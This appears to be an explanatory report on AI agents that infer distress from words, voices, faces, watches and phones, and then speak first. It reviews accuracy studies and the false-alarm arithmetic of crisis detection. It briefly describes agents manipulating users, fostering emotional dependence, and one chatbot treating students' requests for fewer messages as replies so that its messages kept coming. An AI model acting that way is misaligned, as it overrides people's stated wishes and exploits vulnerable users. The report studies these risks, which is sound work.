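# AI agents that respond to detected distress: manipulation, dependence and misjudged intervention

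## What an agent that responds to distress does, step by step

An empathic agent is software that infers a person's emotional state and adapts what it says or does to that state, whether or not the software feels anything. Some only reply, as when a user types that the week has been awful and the chatbot answers with sympathy. Others speak first when they detect signs of distress in a person's messages, voice, face, pulse or phone use, commenting on the distress and suggesting what to do. An unrequested comment, suggestion or alert like this is called a proactive intervention. Researchers have built agents that intervene this way for groups including stressed students and patients in treatment for eating disorders.

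### One patient, six steps

Ana, an invented patient, is 67 and came home eight days ago after a hip replacement. She wears a watch that measures her pulse, movement and sleep. The hospital has also given her an app with an agent that can read the watch's data, her calendar and anything she types. She has a physiotherapy session at eleven on Tuesday. At 9:40 that morning, before she has typed anything, the agent sends her a message that says "You seem anxious today." It suggests postponing the session and sending a message to her nurse.

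The software gets from her wrist to that message, and to whatever follows it, in six steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Ana's morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signal | Body, words, behaviour | Measurements | Resting pulse of 96 against her usual 78; five hours' sleep |
| 2. Inferred state | Measurements, often set against the person's own baseline | A label with a probability | "Anxious", 0.7 |
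| 3. Decision to speak | The probability, a threshold, the time, recent messages | Speak, wait or stay silent | 0.7 exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so speak |
| 4. Comment | The label and stored facts about the person | A sentence | "You seem anxious today" |
| 5. Suggestion | The label, the calendar, a list of permitted actions | A proposed action | Postpone physiotherapy, message the nurse |
| 6. Follow-up or escalation | The person's reply or silence, new measurements | A later check-in, nothing, or a message to another human | If Ana agrees, the nurse receives a note |

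The threshold in the third step is the estimated probability of distress above which the agent acts. Escalation in the last step means that the agent passes a concern to a human, such as a nurse, relative, helpline worker or police officer.

The sentence Ana reads doesn't mention that the software put the chance of anxiety at 0.7. The software loses the remaining 0.3 chance of another cause somewhere between the second step and the fourth. After surgery there are many other possible causes, since pain, fever, coffee and climbing stairs can all raise the pulse. Rosalind Picard, the MIT engineer who named this line of research, noted in the 1995 report *Affective Computing* that heart rate also increases with exercise, which complicates reading an emotion from it.

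The agent's suggestion can be wrong even when it has detected a real problem. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, but may also be confused, be suffering side effects or have refused the drug on purpose, and a reminder only helps someone who forgot. Similarly, the agent may be right that Ana is anxious about her physiotherapy, but if she is anxious because the exercises hurt, postponing them brings relief this morning without addressing the pain.

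The agent uses Ana's response as its next signal, so the steps form a loop. If she postpones the session and her pulse slows, a system that learns from outcomes may record a success, even if her pulse slowed because the coffee wore off.

### Errors and harms

The second step is emotion inference, in which the agent estimates what someone feels from their text, voice, face, body signals or behaviour. The agent can mistakenly treat someone as distressed (a false positive) or fail to notice that someone is distressed (a false negative).

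Suppose the hospital gives the app to 100 patients, and 20 of them are distressed on a given morning. The agent flags 15 of the 20, so its sensitivity, the share of distressed people it flags, is 75%. It also flags 8 of the 80 who are not distressed, so its specificity, the share of people not distressed whom it leaves unflagged, is 90%. A developer would probably quote those two figures, but for Ana, looking at her phone, the useful figure is precision, the share of flagged people who are distressed. Here it is 15 out of 23, or about 65%, so roughly one message in three goes to a patient who is not distressed.

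A misjudged intervention is a comment, suggestion or alert that does not fit the person's actual condition or circumstances, as when coffee raises Ana's pulse and the agent's response leads her to skip her exercises. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Emotional dependence is needing the agent for comfort or emotional control so much that one's own coping, relationships or care suffer. Better sensors would reduce misjudged interventions, but manipulation and dependence can occur even when the agent's inferences are correct, and an agent that reads Ana perfectly may have more to exploit.

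### From answering to speaking first

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the earliest predecessor of these programs, which could only reply to the user. It imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what the user typed. It scanned the sentence for a keyword, matched a template and filled in a stock reply, so "I am" followed by any words could become "How long have you been" followed by the same words. When a user typed that her boyfriend said she was depressed much of the time, the program replied that it was sorry to hear she was depressed. It had not inferred her depression, because she had typed it herself. Weizenbaum thought users credited the program with knowledge and insight it did not have.

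Picard's 1995 report proposed that computers should detect emotion and called the field affective computing, which it defined as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". The book that grew out of the report, *Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997), added "deliberately" before "influences". The report imagines a computer piano teacher that watches the pupil's face. If the pupil looks distressed while playing without mistakes, the cause might be a moving requiem or a stuck key, and the teacher might need to ask.

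Woebot, a chatbot [launched in 2017], asked users how they felt. It delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought.

 

The chatbot Woebot opened each conversation by asking about the user's mood and chose its content based on the answer, according to *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports a two-week trial of Woebot with 70 people aged 18 to 28. Staff of Woebot's maker co-wrote the paper. Depressive symptoms fell more with Woebot than with a self-help e-book, by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations according to the review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. The company announced that it would retire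 the app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

Health researchers were meanwhile working on timing. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is health support whose timing and content adjust to a person's measured state. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, by Nahum-Shani and colleagues, sets out the standard framework, most of which matches Ana's loop. "Tailoring variables" are the signals and inferred states, "decision points" and "decision rules" determine when to speak and what to offer, and "intervention options" are the available kinds of support. The framework also requires designers to name a short-term and a long-term goal, which the loop does not. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes a stop-smoking programme that follows this framework. Every two waking hours, a rule uses the participant's self-reported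 stress to select an easy coping exercise, a harder one or no prompt at all.

For *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, Van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025) searched nine databases up to August 2023 and found only five such programmes in mental health. Two used body sensors, and the other three relied on what people reported about themselves.

*ComPeer* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot for stressed university students that starts conversations on its own. Once a user has been silent for five minutes, a language model searches the finished exchange for something worth returning to, such as an illness, a bad mood or an exam, and picks a time later that day to bring it up. Each planned message gets an importance score between 0 and 1. At the chosen time, the program draws a random number in the same range and sends the message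 only if the score is higher, so a message scored 0.8 goes out about four times in five. If the user leaves a message unanswered, the program holds back the others for three hours. An earlier prototype without these limits sent 6.6 messages a day, which its testers found exhausting.

ComPeer can reflect a user's feeling back in a reply ("I understand your current annoyance"), but not in a message it sends unprompted. In those messages it may only ask questions, offer encouragement, invite the user to think, or share something from its own fictional life. Its designers reasoned that the user has to express a feeling before the chatbot can reflect it. Ana's agent doesn't wait for the user to express one.

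In the trial, 12 students used ComPeer for a week and 12 used a version that only replied when messaged. Stress fell in both groups, from 24.45 to 19.75 on a 40-point scale with ComPeer and from 23.54 to 17.17 with the reply-only version, and the groups did not differ significantly. Daily ratings of relief averaged 4.77 out of 7 in both. Relief ratings rose over the week with ComPeer and fell slightly without it, but ratings of how hard the chatbot tried to help fell faster with ComPeer. These trends are weak evidence because each group had only 12 people and the trial tested eleven such ratings.

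ComPeer had a clearer effect on how much students used the chatbot. Its users had about 20 conversations each, compared with 11 in the other group. Some found the messages disruptive. Students who asked for fewer messages at busy times could still get the next one, because the program counted the request as a reply. Liu, Zhao and colleagues warn that a strong bond with the chatbot could turn into dependence and damage users' other relationships.

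### Why speaking first carries more risk

Unlike someone who types "I am unhappy", Ana hasn't told the software how she feels or chosen to raise the matter. She may have been trying not to think about the operation, or may not want her hospital's software discussing her nerves. She also can't easily check the software's claim about how she feels, because the evidence is in a watch. Mental health experts who tried EmBot, a prototype chatbot that starts a conversation when a wearable detects stress, said users may give such a system more authority than an ordinary chatbot (Dongre, Neupane and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management*).

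Designers of just-in-time support aim for states of "vulnerability", when a person is at risk of a bad outcome, because help may do the most good then. An agent that works as intended will therefore often speak to people when they are frightened, tired or low, and least inclined to argue with a suggestion. Van Genugten and colleagues note that a stressed person may be unable to use help, and that a calmer moment can be better. The framework has a separate term, "receptivity", for whether someone can take in and use support at that moment. The software might infer something about Ana's vulnerability from a high pulse, but very little about her receptivity.

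### The kinds in use or under study in 2026

General assistants reach the most people. Pillay (2026), in *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’*, reported survey data from 70 countries in which two-thirds of regular AI users turned to a chatbot at least monthly for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters. Users mostly start these conversations themselves. But AI companies are investing in better detection of emotion in the voice, which would let an assistant remark on feelings the user never put into words. Picard told Pillay that researchers developed the technology "to help people flourish" and that the companies were not using it in that spirit.

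Companion apps offer a continuing relationship with an artificial character. Ding and colleagues list emotional dependency and blurred roles among the apps' weaknesses. Chatbots triggered by wearables, such as EmBot, are at an earlier stage. EmBot's developers simulated the stress readings for their interviews and have not yet studied it with ordinary users.

Patient-support agents differ most in how much they leave to the software. SenseSupport, one of the five programmes in van Genugten's review, accompanies weekly therapy for bulimia. A glucose sensor takes a reading every five minutes, an algorithm checks for signs of fasting, bingeing or purging, and the patient gets a reminder at that moment, for instance to eat regularly. In iREST, a programme for military personnel with insomnia, an algorithm proposes a sleep tip and a clinician judges whether it fits. Researchers have also tested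 chatbots for distress that comes with a physical complaint. In the trial *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, they encouraged people with persistent ringing in the ears to use Woebot daily for eight weeks.

### The case for speaking first

People in difficulty often do not ask for help, and an agent that only replies to messages will miss every patient who never types anything. The best measurements of how well an agent can detect unspoken need come from online surveys. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) report that often fewer than 10% of people filling in such surveys use the optional explanations. They gave 32 participants hard general-knowledge questions and used skin conductance and mouse movements to predict when each person needed help. When help was timed to those predictions, 22.9% of cases were missed and 62%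 of answers were correct, compared with 50.9% and 41% when help came at random or deliberately wrong moments. Being stuck on a survey question is very different from being frightened after an operation, and a survey participant can say afterwards whether the help was useful. Still, the experiment shows that sensors can detect some of the people who need help but would not have asked for it.

The other main argument is that human support is scarce. A nurse cannot watch Ana all morning, and friends are not always free. One early tester of ComPeer valued its messages because "in real life, I seldom receive proactive support from other people". Some people also find software easier to confide in. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) cites research in which people often disclosed more to AI than to humans because they feared human judgement. In Muthukumar's own experiment, 30 raters scored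 chatbot replies at 4.1 out of 5 for compassion and replies by health professionals at 2.6. The chatbots dated from January 2024, so current ones may well do better. However, raters tended to prefer longer replies, and the professionals were writing for modest pay on a crowdsourcing site, not to their own patients.

Timing also matters because distress comes and goes. A weekly appointment may fall on a good day, and advice from Thursday's session can be hard to recall on a bad Sunday night. Just-in-time programmes have done well where researchers have tested them most. Van Genugten and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found moderate to large effects on outcomes such as weight loss and smoking, compared with no treatment and with programmes that did not adapt. They describe the first results for mental health as positive, but those results come from a handful of small studies, and little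 evidence supported the rules for when to intervene.

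## How distress is inferred from words, voices, faces and body signals

Ana's agent turned a pulse of 96 and a short night's sleep into the label "anxious" with a probability of 0.7. Software learns to do this from many examples, each pairing a message, recording or pulse reading with a label for the emotion. It finds which measurements tend to go with which labels, then estimates the label for someone new.

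The meaning of a distress estimate depends on who labelled the software's training data. In some datasets, people rated their own feelings. In most of the large ones, strangers read or watched the material later and labelled the emotion they thought they saw. Software trained on strangers' labels estimates how distressed a person would seem to a stranger, which may differ from how distressed the person is. For lasting conditions such as depression, Schlicher, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Emotionally adaptive support*, a review of emotion-sensing software in mental health, that most clinical systems use standard questionnaires instead.

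| Channel | What the software measures | Usual check on the label | A typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, emoji, sometimes posting times | Outside readers' labels | Dark humour taken for despair |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, rhythm, the words spoken | Listeners' ratings | Lively talk taken for agitation |
| Face | Movements of the brows, eyes and mouth | Viewers' labels, or the emotion an actor tried to show | A blank face taken for calm |
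| Watch | Pulse, variation between beats, movement | Self-ratings, stressful laboratory tasks | Excitement or a flight of stairs taken for stress |
| Phone | Location, movement, screen use, sleep times | Self-ratings, questionnaires | A day in bed with flu taken for withdrawal |

### Text

Early systems looked for emotional words. Current ones can give the whole message to a language model with a list of emotions and ask it to choose. Choosing is easy when the writer names the feeling ("I'm scared of falling again"), but people often don't.

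*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and language models identify the emotions that writers say their own posts express. In the study, 123 American social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and ticked every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Other people and five language models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same posts. Averaged across the emotions, the models identified 50% of those the writers had ticked, and 38% of the models' labels were right. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race were also right 38% of the time, but they identified only 29% of the ticked emotions. Readers from other groups identified 24%.

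The models did better than human strangers, mainly because they missed less. But readers from the writer's own group matched or beat the models on sadness and grief, the emotions a distress-detecting agent would most need to recognize.

These scores probably understate how well an agent would do if it only had to separate distressed people from everyone else, since mistaking annoyance for anger counted as an error here. Newer models would probably score higher too. But the writers judged what their posts expressed, up to a year after writing them, and people post things they don't feel. The gap between a message and its writer's feelings at the time could well be larger than the one Li and colleagues measured. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports a similar gap in customer-service conversations. Agreement between participants' own emotion labels and those of outside annotators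 averaged 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Models have scored much higher on other text tasks. Schlicher and colleagues cite one that predicted depression risk from Twitter users' posts, pictures and posting times. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.93, compared with 0.40 for the language models in Li's experiment. But the Twitter model classified a person from a posting history, whereas an agent deciding whether to speak may have only a message or two.

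Irony causes the most errors in short messages. If Ana types "this physio will be the death of me", she is almost certainly joking, and a friend would know it. A program that screens messages for suicide risk raises a false alarm if it takes her literally, but if it learns to ignore such phrases, it will eventually miss someone who means them. Because the words are the same in both cases, better text analysis can't fully solve this without more information about the writer.

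A careful human reader would at least be unsure. Language models seem to be worse at registering this uncertainty. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that they capture the labels people choose but not how uncertain people are about them. If so, a language model's score of 0.7 for anxiety doesn't mean that seven in ten readers would agree with the label, let alone that seven in ten people who write such things are anxious.

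### Voice

Voice software analyzes the sound of speech, often together with a transcript. Many systems produce two numbers instead of a named emotion. One is valence, which runs from negative to positive, and the other is activation, which runs from calm to excited. Anxiety and weary sadness are both negative, but anxiety is higher in activation.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast speech that listeners had rated, then tested them on monologues by people who rated their own state just after speaking. They measured agreement with a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For activation (how calm or energized someone is), the sound-based model's predictions agreed moderately with outside listeners' ratings (0.48) but hardly at all with the speakers' own (0.03). Agreement with the speakers was higher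 for valence (how negative or positive someone feels), at about 0.3 for models that used the transcript.

The human listeners had the same trouble. Agreement between their ratings and the speakers' own was −0.04 for activation, or how worked up the speakers felt, and 0.30 for valence. The software had learned to reproduce listeners' judgments, and listeners could not judge activation.

Speakers and outside raters agreed much more closely in a second dataset, of acted conversations (0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence). Those speakers rated themselves later, while watching the recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think this timing probably explains the difference, which makes sense because someone watching a recording of themselves is a kind of outside observer. If so, a developer could make a system look more accurate just by asking people to rate themselves later.

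The most encouraging result concerns speech about things that matter to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate the personal significance of each passage from 1 to 5. Agreement on valence reached 0.8 for the most significant monologues, against roughly zero for the least significant. Distress usually concerns something that matters, so an agent may do better with distressed people than the averages suggest. The result would be firmer if people had rated the significance. The researchers checked only a tenth of the model's ratings, and only for obvious errors. They did not repeat the analysis for activation because it was too unreliable. An agent listening to Ana talk about her hip might learn that she feels bad but not whether she is agitated or worn out, and it would need to know both to call her "anxious".

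### Faces, and whether emotions have signatures

Face-reading software tracks small muscle movements, such as a lowered brow or raised lip corners, and matches combinations of them to emotions. *From seeing to showing* traces the idea behind this from Darwin, who thought facial expressions evolved for communication, to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise have expressions that people everywhere recognise. If that is right, each emotion has a more or less distinctive expression that engineers could design software to detect.

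Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that facial expressions are too unreliable to infer emotions from. They accept that people scowl when angry and frown when sad more often than chance would predict. But for a scowl to reveal anger, it would have to appear most times someone is angry and rarely at other times, across different situations and populations. The best summary they had was a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The expected face appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, and in 15% to 25% for individual emotions. Software that relied on the expected sad face would therefore miss about four in five sad people, and might log them as calm.

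There is less evidence on the opposite error, because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. They do show that things other than emotion affect facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues describe a study of judo fighters in which only 8 of 55 winners produced the smile that supposedly marks real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with someone when they did. In their review, Barrett and colleagues also argue that pulse and other bodily measures don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another.

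Alan Cowen and colleagues replied that a model limited to six emotions and the face is too crude. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, also titled *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they argue that people express more than 20 emotions through face, voice and body together, in ways that vary with culture and situation, and that large statistical models could learn these patterns. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) give the universal view some further support in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. Across 21 studies, the production of expressions was largely universal, with cultural variation that depended on whether people made the faces spontaneously or on request.

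That finding is compatible with Barrett's percentages, since people in every culture could share the same loose link between feelings and facial expressions. An evolutionary view of emotion also doesn't require every emotion to have its own signature. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* points out that jealousy and regret seem to have no distinctive facial expression.

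In practice the two sides disagree less than the argument suggests, because both think a face means little without its context. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios, which raters sorted by 13 emotions. The actors' faces were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise, and viewers judged the photographs differently when they also saw the scenario.

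Researchers still disagree about how much better a machine gets at inferring emotion when it also has the voice, the situation and the person's history. For software that infers a feeling from the face alone, Barrett's side has the stronger case. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) criticises another weakness in the research behind such software, its traditional use of posed faces. People asked to pose an emotion produce the stereotypical expression more reliably than people who are feeling the emotion.

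### Watches

A smartwatch shines light into the wrist and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs light, so the reflection changes with each heartbeat. *The Use of Digitally Assessed Stress Levels to Model Change Processes* explains this method for a Garmin watch, which computes a stress score every three minutes from the pulse and the variation between beats. The exact formula is a trade secret, but scores range from 0 to 100, and Garmin calls anything above 75 high stress.

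*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of that score against people's reported feelings. For three months, students in the Netherlands wore the watch and answered four short surveys a day on their phones. The study reports a sample of 781 students, 730 of whom had enough data for the stress analysis. The researchers compared the average score in the half hour around each survey with the student's answer to "I feel stressed right now", on a scale from 1 to 7.

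When a student reported one point more stress than usual, the watch score rose by an average of 0.49 points out of 100. The standardised association was 0.026, where 1 would be a perfect match. Scores were around 20 points higher later in the day than in the morning, a difference about forty times as large as that for one point of reported stress. For a substantial number of students, the watch score fell when reported stress rose. Siepe and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 combinations of time window and timing, and the average rise was never more than 0.67 points.

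Careless survey answers can't fully explain the mismatch, because the same students' answers about sleep matched the watch data. Each extra point of reported sleep quality went with about 20 more minutes of measured sleep, a standardised link of 0.26. The link for tiredness was in between, at 0.08. Exercise can't fully explain the mismatch either, because the researchers discarded the readings the watch had marked as physical activity.

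A likelier reason is that the heart reacts to good excitement as well as bad. *Are you stressed or just excited?* followed 95 Dutch university students for 28 days and found that the Garmin score was associated with moderate and intense positive emotions, but not with negative ones. Eiko Fried, who worked on Siepe's study, said in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) that a faster heartbeat could equally mean fear, excitement or sexual arousal.

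The score itself may also be part of the problem. More than half of all readings fell at or below 25, the top of the "no stress" band, and the distribution of scores has a break at that value. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the company wanted to avoid telling customers too often that they were stressed. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on 60 people in the laboratory, where there is less to confuse the signal. The score separated stressful tasks from rest, but heart rate alone tracked how stressed people felt more closely than the score did.

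### What a mismatch proves

The watch may still measure the body well, because felt stress and bodily arousal may be different things that are both called stress. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which the same model of watch recorded more stress after a vaccination, even in people who noticed no side effects. A score that detects strain people don't feel could help predict illness.

Self-report also has faults. Siepe's survey used a single question, and most students reported low stress, so there were few stressed moments to detect. Barrett and colleagues note that people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and that some have lasting difficulty putting feelings into words. They also see a circularity in testing whether a signal reveals an emotion, because the researcher must already know that the emotion is present, and every way of knowing this relies at some point on human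 judgement.

Researchers can try to avoid this by checking sensors against events. *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* describes models built for individual medical students to tell a week with a major exam from an ordinary one. But detecting exam weeks isn't the same as detecting distress, since some people take exams calmly and others have a terrible week without one.

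Whether a mismatch shows that the agent was wrong therefore depends on what it told the user. If Ana's message had been "Your pulse is higher than usual", it could have been true however she felt. But "You seem anxious today" is a claim about her feelings, and her own account, though fallible, is the best evidence available. Judged against people's own accounts, the watch score in Siepe's study was almost useless as a measure of how they felt.

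### Phones, personal baselines and PULSE

A phone records behaviour, which is a less direct sign of emotion than pulse. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* describes a typical set-up, in which an app sampled location and movement for one minute in every eleven and logged phone use, while participants rated their sadness, happiness, irritability and stress once a day for up to a year. A program can then look for patterns, such as more time at home on sad days.

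Such patterns often don't hold in new data. In a comparison of 18 algorithms on four datasets, many attempts to detect depression in one dataset after training on another performed near chance. The usual reply is that the software should compare each person's behavior with their own usual behavior. Five hundred steps is a bad day for a runner but a very good one for Ana, and late-night scrolling means little in someone who does it every night.

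*PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) eight tools for querying a person's phone data. The model might retrieve a summary of the day, examine screen use over the last few hours, compare it with the person's normal level at that time, and find similar cases from other patients, including how those patients said they felt. It makes its predictions after several such steps.

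The researchers tested it on data from 50 cancer survivors who filled in 4,112 short diary surveys over about five weeks. The predictions that matter most for an agent that starts the conversation are whether the person wanted to change how they felt and whether they were available for support.

Wang and colleagues scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the hospital with 100 patients, 20 of them distressed, an app that never flagged anyone would have an ordinary accuracy of 80%. Its sensitivity would be 0% and its specificity 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The app that caught 75% of distressed patients and left 90% of the others alone would score 0.825.

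| What the model received | Wanted to change how they felt | Available for support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed summary of phone data | 0.507 | 0.542 |
| Tools for querying phone data | 0.651 | 0.713 |
| Fixed summary plus current diary entry | 0.655 | 0.552 |
| Tools plus current diary entry | 0.743 | 0.722 |

The tools helped a lot, which supports the case for baselines and context. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model with tools also had more information, and the researchers did not test the personal comparisons separately. The term "phone data" is also slightly misleading, because even without the current diary entry, the model could use the person's answers from earlier days.

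The model scored 0.743 when it could read the person's current diary entry and 0.651 when the researchers withheld it. Much of the signal was in the writing, since a far simpler text classifier trained on other participants' entries would have scored about 0.68. The diary made almost no difference to predictions of whether the person was available, which depends more on routine.

PULSE also predicted whether a person's negative mood was unusually high for them. With the diary, its balanced accuracy was 0.716, and it wrongly flagged 16.9% of the moments when negative mood was not unusually high. Those two figures imply a sensitivity of about 60%, so it missed roughly two in five of the moments when negative mood was unusually high. Its numerical ratings of negative mood averaged 6.2, compared with the 3.2 people reported, so an agent that relied on those ratings would overestimate how bad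 people felt.

The researchers tested the system on previously collected data, so nobody received support based on its predictions. Every prediction also concerned a moment when the participant had answered a survey. An agent like Ana's is supposed to help when people have not answered, and at those moments they may not have their phone with them either. The result is a good reason to run a live trial, which PULSE's designers call for.

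### Who gets misread, and why patients are hard

Average accuracy hides large differences between people. *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing* (Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024) summarises audits of face-reading software. One found that the software rated Black faces as angrier than white ones. Another found poorer performance on people over 34 and around the eyes of people wearing glasses. The errors vary in direction and differ between products, so an audit of one product is weak evidence about another.

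Culture affects both how people show emotion on their faces and how others label it. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that people in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust less well than people in Western ones. Gallant and colleagues describe an experiment in which Japanese students smiled to mask their feelings about stressful films when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while American students' faces stayed the same. A patient may well mask distress in the same way on a video call with a consultant. Text poses a similar problem, since readers in Li's experiment did worse with writers unlike themselves. Telling the language models the writer's demographic details helped only slightly. Dialect probably adds to the problem, because a phrase or intonation that is ordinary in one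 place can sound curt or dejected to a labeller from another.

Emotion-recognition models fail most seriously on people who are ill. Schlicher and colleagues cite a test in which models trained only on healthy people performed at or below chance on clinical recordings. A little retraining on the clinical recordings restored performance, but someone has to collect such recordings for each group of patients. Schlicher and colleagues add that medication can change how emotion shows.

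Illness and its treatment can hide distress or mimic it. Beta blockers slow the heart, so a terrified patient who takes them may have an unremarkable pulse. Pain raises the pulse and tightens the face even in someone who isn't frightened. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face and flatten the voice, which software could mistake for calm or depression. The questionnaires that developers use as a check have a similar weakness, since bad sleep and fatigue count towards a depression score but are also effects of surgery and chemotherapy.

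Research samples often leave these patients out. Siepe's study excluded students with moderate or severe depression and those in treatment for it. PULSE did test patients, but 90% of its 50 participants were women and 94% were White.

Personal baselines help least with people whose bodies have just changed. Ana's usual pulse of 78 may have been measured before her hip replacement. Eight days after the operation, with new painkillers, broken sleep and less movement, she has no usual state to compare with. By the time the agent has learned a new baseline, she may have recovered.

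## When to speak: rare crises, thresholds and false alarms

Even an agent with far better sensors than Ana's watch would have to decide when an estimate of distress justifies a message. That decision depends on both how common the distress is and how well the agent detects it. When a condition is rare, most of the alerts from even a very accurate detector can be false alarms.

### Rare crises

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about one in 670, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania are rarer, at 0.07%.

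If 1,500 of a million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of them. The sensitivity and specificity are assumed, because OpenAI's post gives neither for its own detector. The detector would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Its precision would therefore be 1,350 out of 11,335, or about 12%, so roughly seven in eight flags would be false alarms.

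| Sensitivity | Specificity | Rightly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 150 | 999 | 57% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 750 | 750 | 100 | 88% |

Moving from the first row to the second requires a better detector. A developer who can't build one can raise the threshold instead, which reduces false alarms but misses more people in crisis, as in the third row.

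A flag can be strong evidence and still leave a user unlikely to be at risk, because so few users are. Before any flag, the odds that a user is in the group at risk are about 1 to 666. A flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The new odds are 90 to 666, a probability of about 12%.

In a footnote, OpenAI accepts that achieving useful recall (also called sensitivity) requires tolerating some false positives. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test that caught every case of that disease would still need a specificity above 99.99% for most of its flags to be correct.

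Single messages are harder to screen than whole conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, the detector in the first row would be right about roughly 4% of the messages it flagged.

The same arithmetic makes the prevalence hard to measure. Counting the first detector's flags would give an estimate of 1.1% of users at risk, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that small differences in measurement can affect them significantly. The 0.15% figure also leaves out people who hide their intent or only hint at it.

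The users a detector wrongly flags probably include a disproportionate number of novelists, nursing students and people grieving for someone who died by suicide. Some of them might welcome a kind question, so a false alarm can sometimes be helpful, but they would be much less likely to welcome a visit from the police.

### Common distress, checked often

Ordinary distress is far more common than suicidal planning, which improves precision, but software detects it much less accurately. Wang and colleagues, who built the PULSE system for cancer survivors, found that participants wanted to change how they felt at 35% of surveyed moments and were available for support at 64%. If the two are unrelated, both were true at about 22% of moments.

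Suppose that 20% of moments call for a message, and that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.743, the balanced accuracy PULSE reached when it had a diary entry to read. Out of 1,000 moments, the agent would send a needed message at 149 and an unneeded one at 206. Its precision would be about 42%, much better than 12%, but most of its messages would still be false alarms.

PULSE's actual predictions of unusually negative mood were more precise than those in the example, because such moods were more common and the system flagged them less readily. They made up about 32% of the moments, and the system predicted them in 30%. Combined with its false-alarm rate of 16.9%, these figures imply a precision of about 62%.

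These figures describe one decision at a time, and an agent like Ana's makes many. Suppose it checks four times a day with 95% specificity, and the person is never distressed all week. The chance of no false alarms in 28 checks is 0.95^28, or 24%, so there is a 76% chance of at least one. The average is 1.4 a week. Even at 99% specificity, about a quarter of people who were fine all week would get a message about distress. If an agent acted on every new score from a Garmin watch, which produces one every three minutes, it would raise an average of 24 false alarms a day at 95% specificity.

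The 76% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. Someone whose pulse runs high because of a thyroid condition will set off the agent repeatedly, while other people may never hear from it. In the extreme case, an agent with 95% specificity would misread the same 5% of people at every check and never misread anyone else. The average would still be 1.4 false alarms per person a week, but each person in that 5% would get 28. Patients with unusual bodies or routines seem most likely to be in that group.

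A developer can reduce false alarms by having the agent wait for two flags in a row before it speaks. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% per check would fall to 0.25% for a pair of checks. But an agent with 75% sensitivity would then catch only 56% of distressed people in those two checks, and it would speak later. That delay is dangerous for someone planning suicide that night, though it is reasonable for a low mood that lasts days.

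### Deriving the threshold

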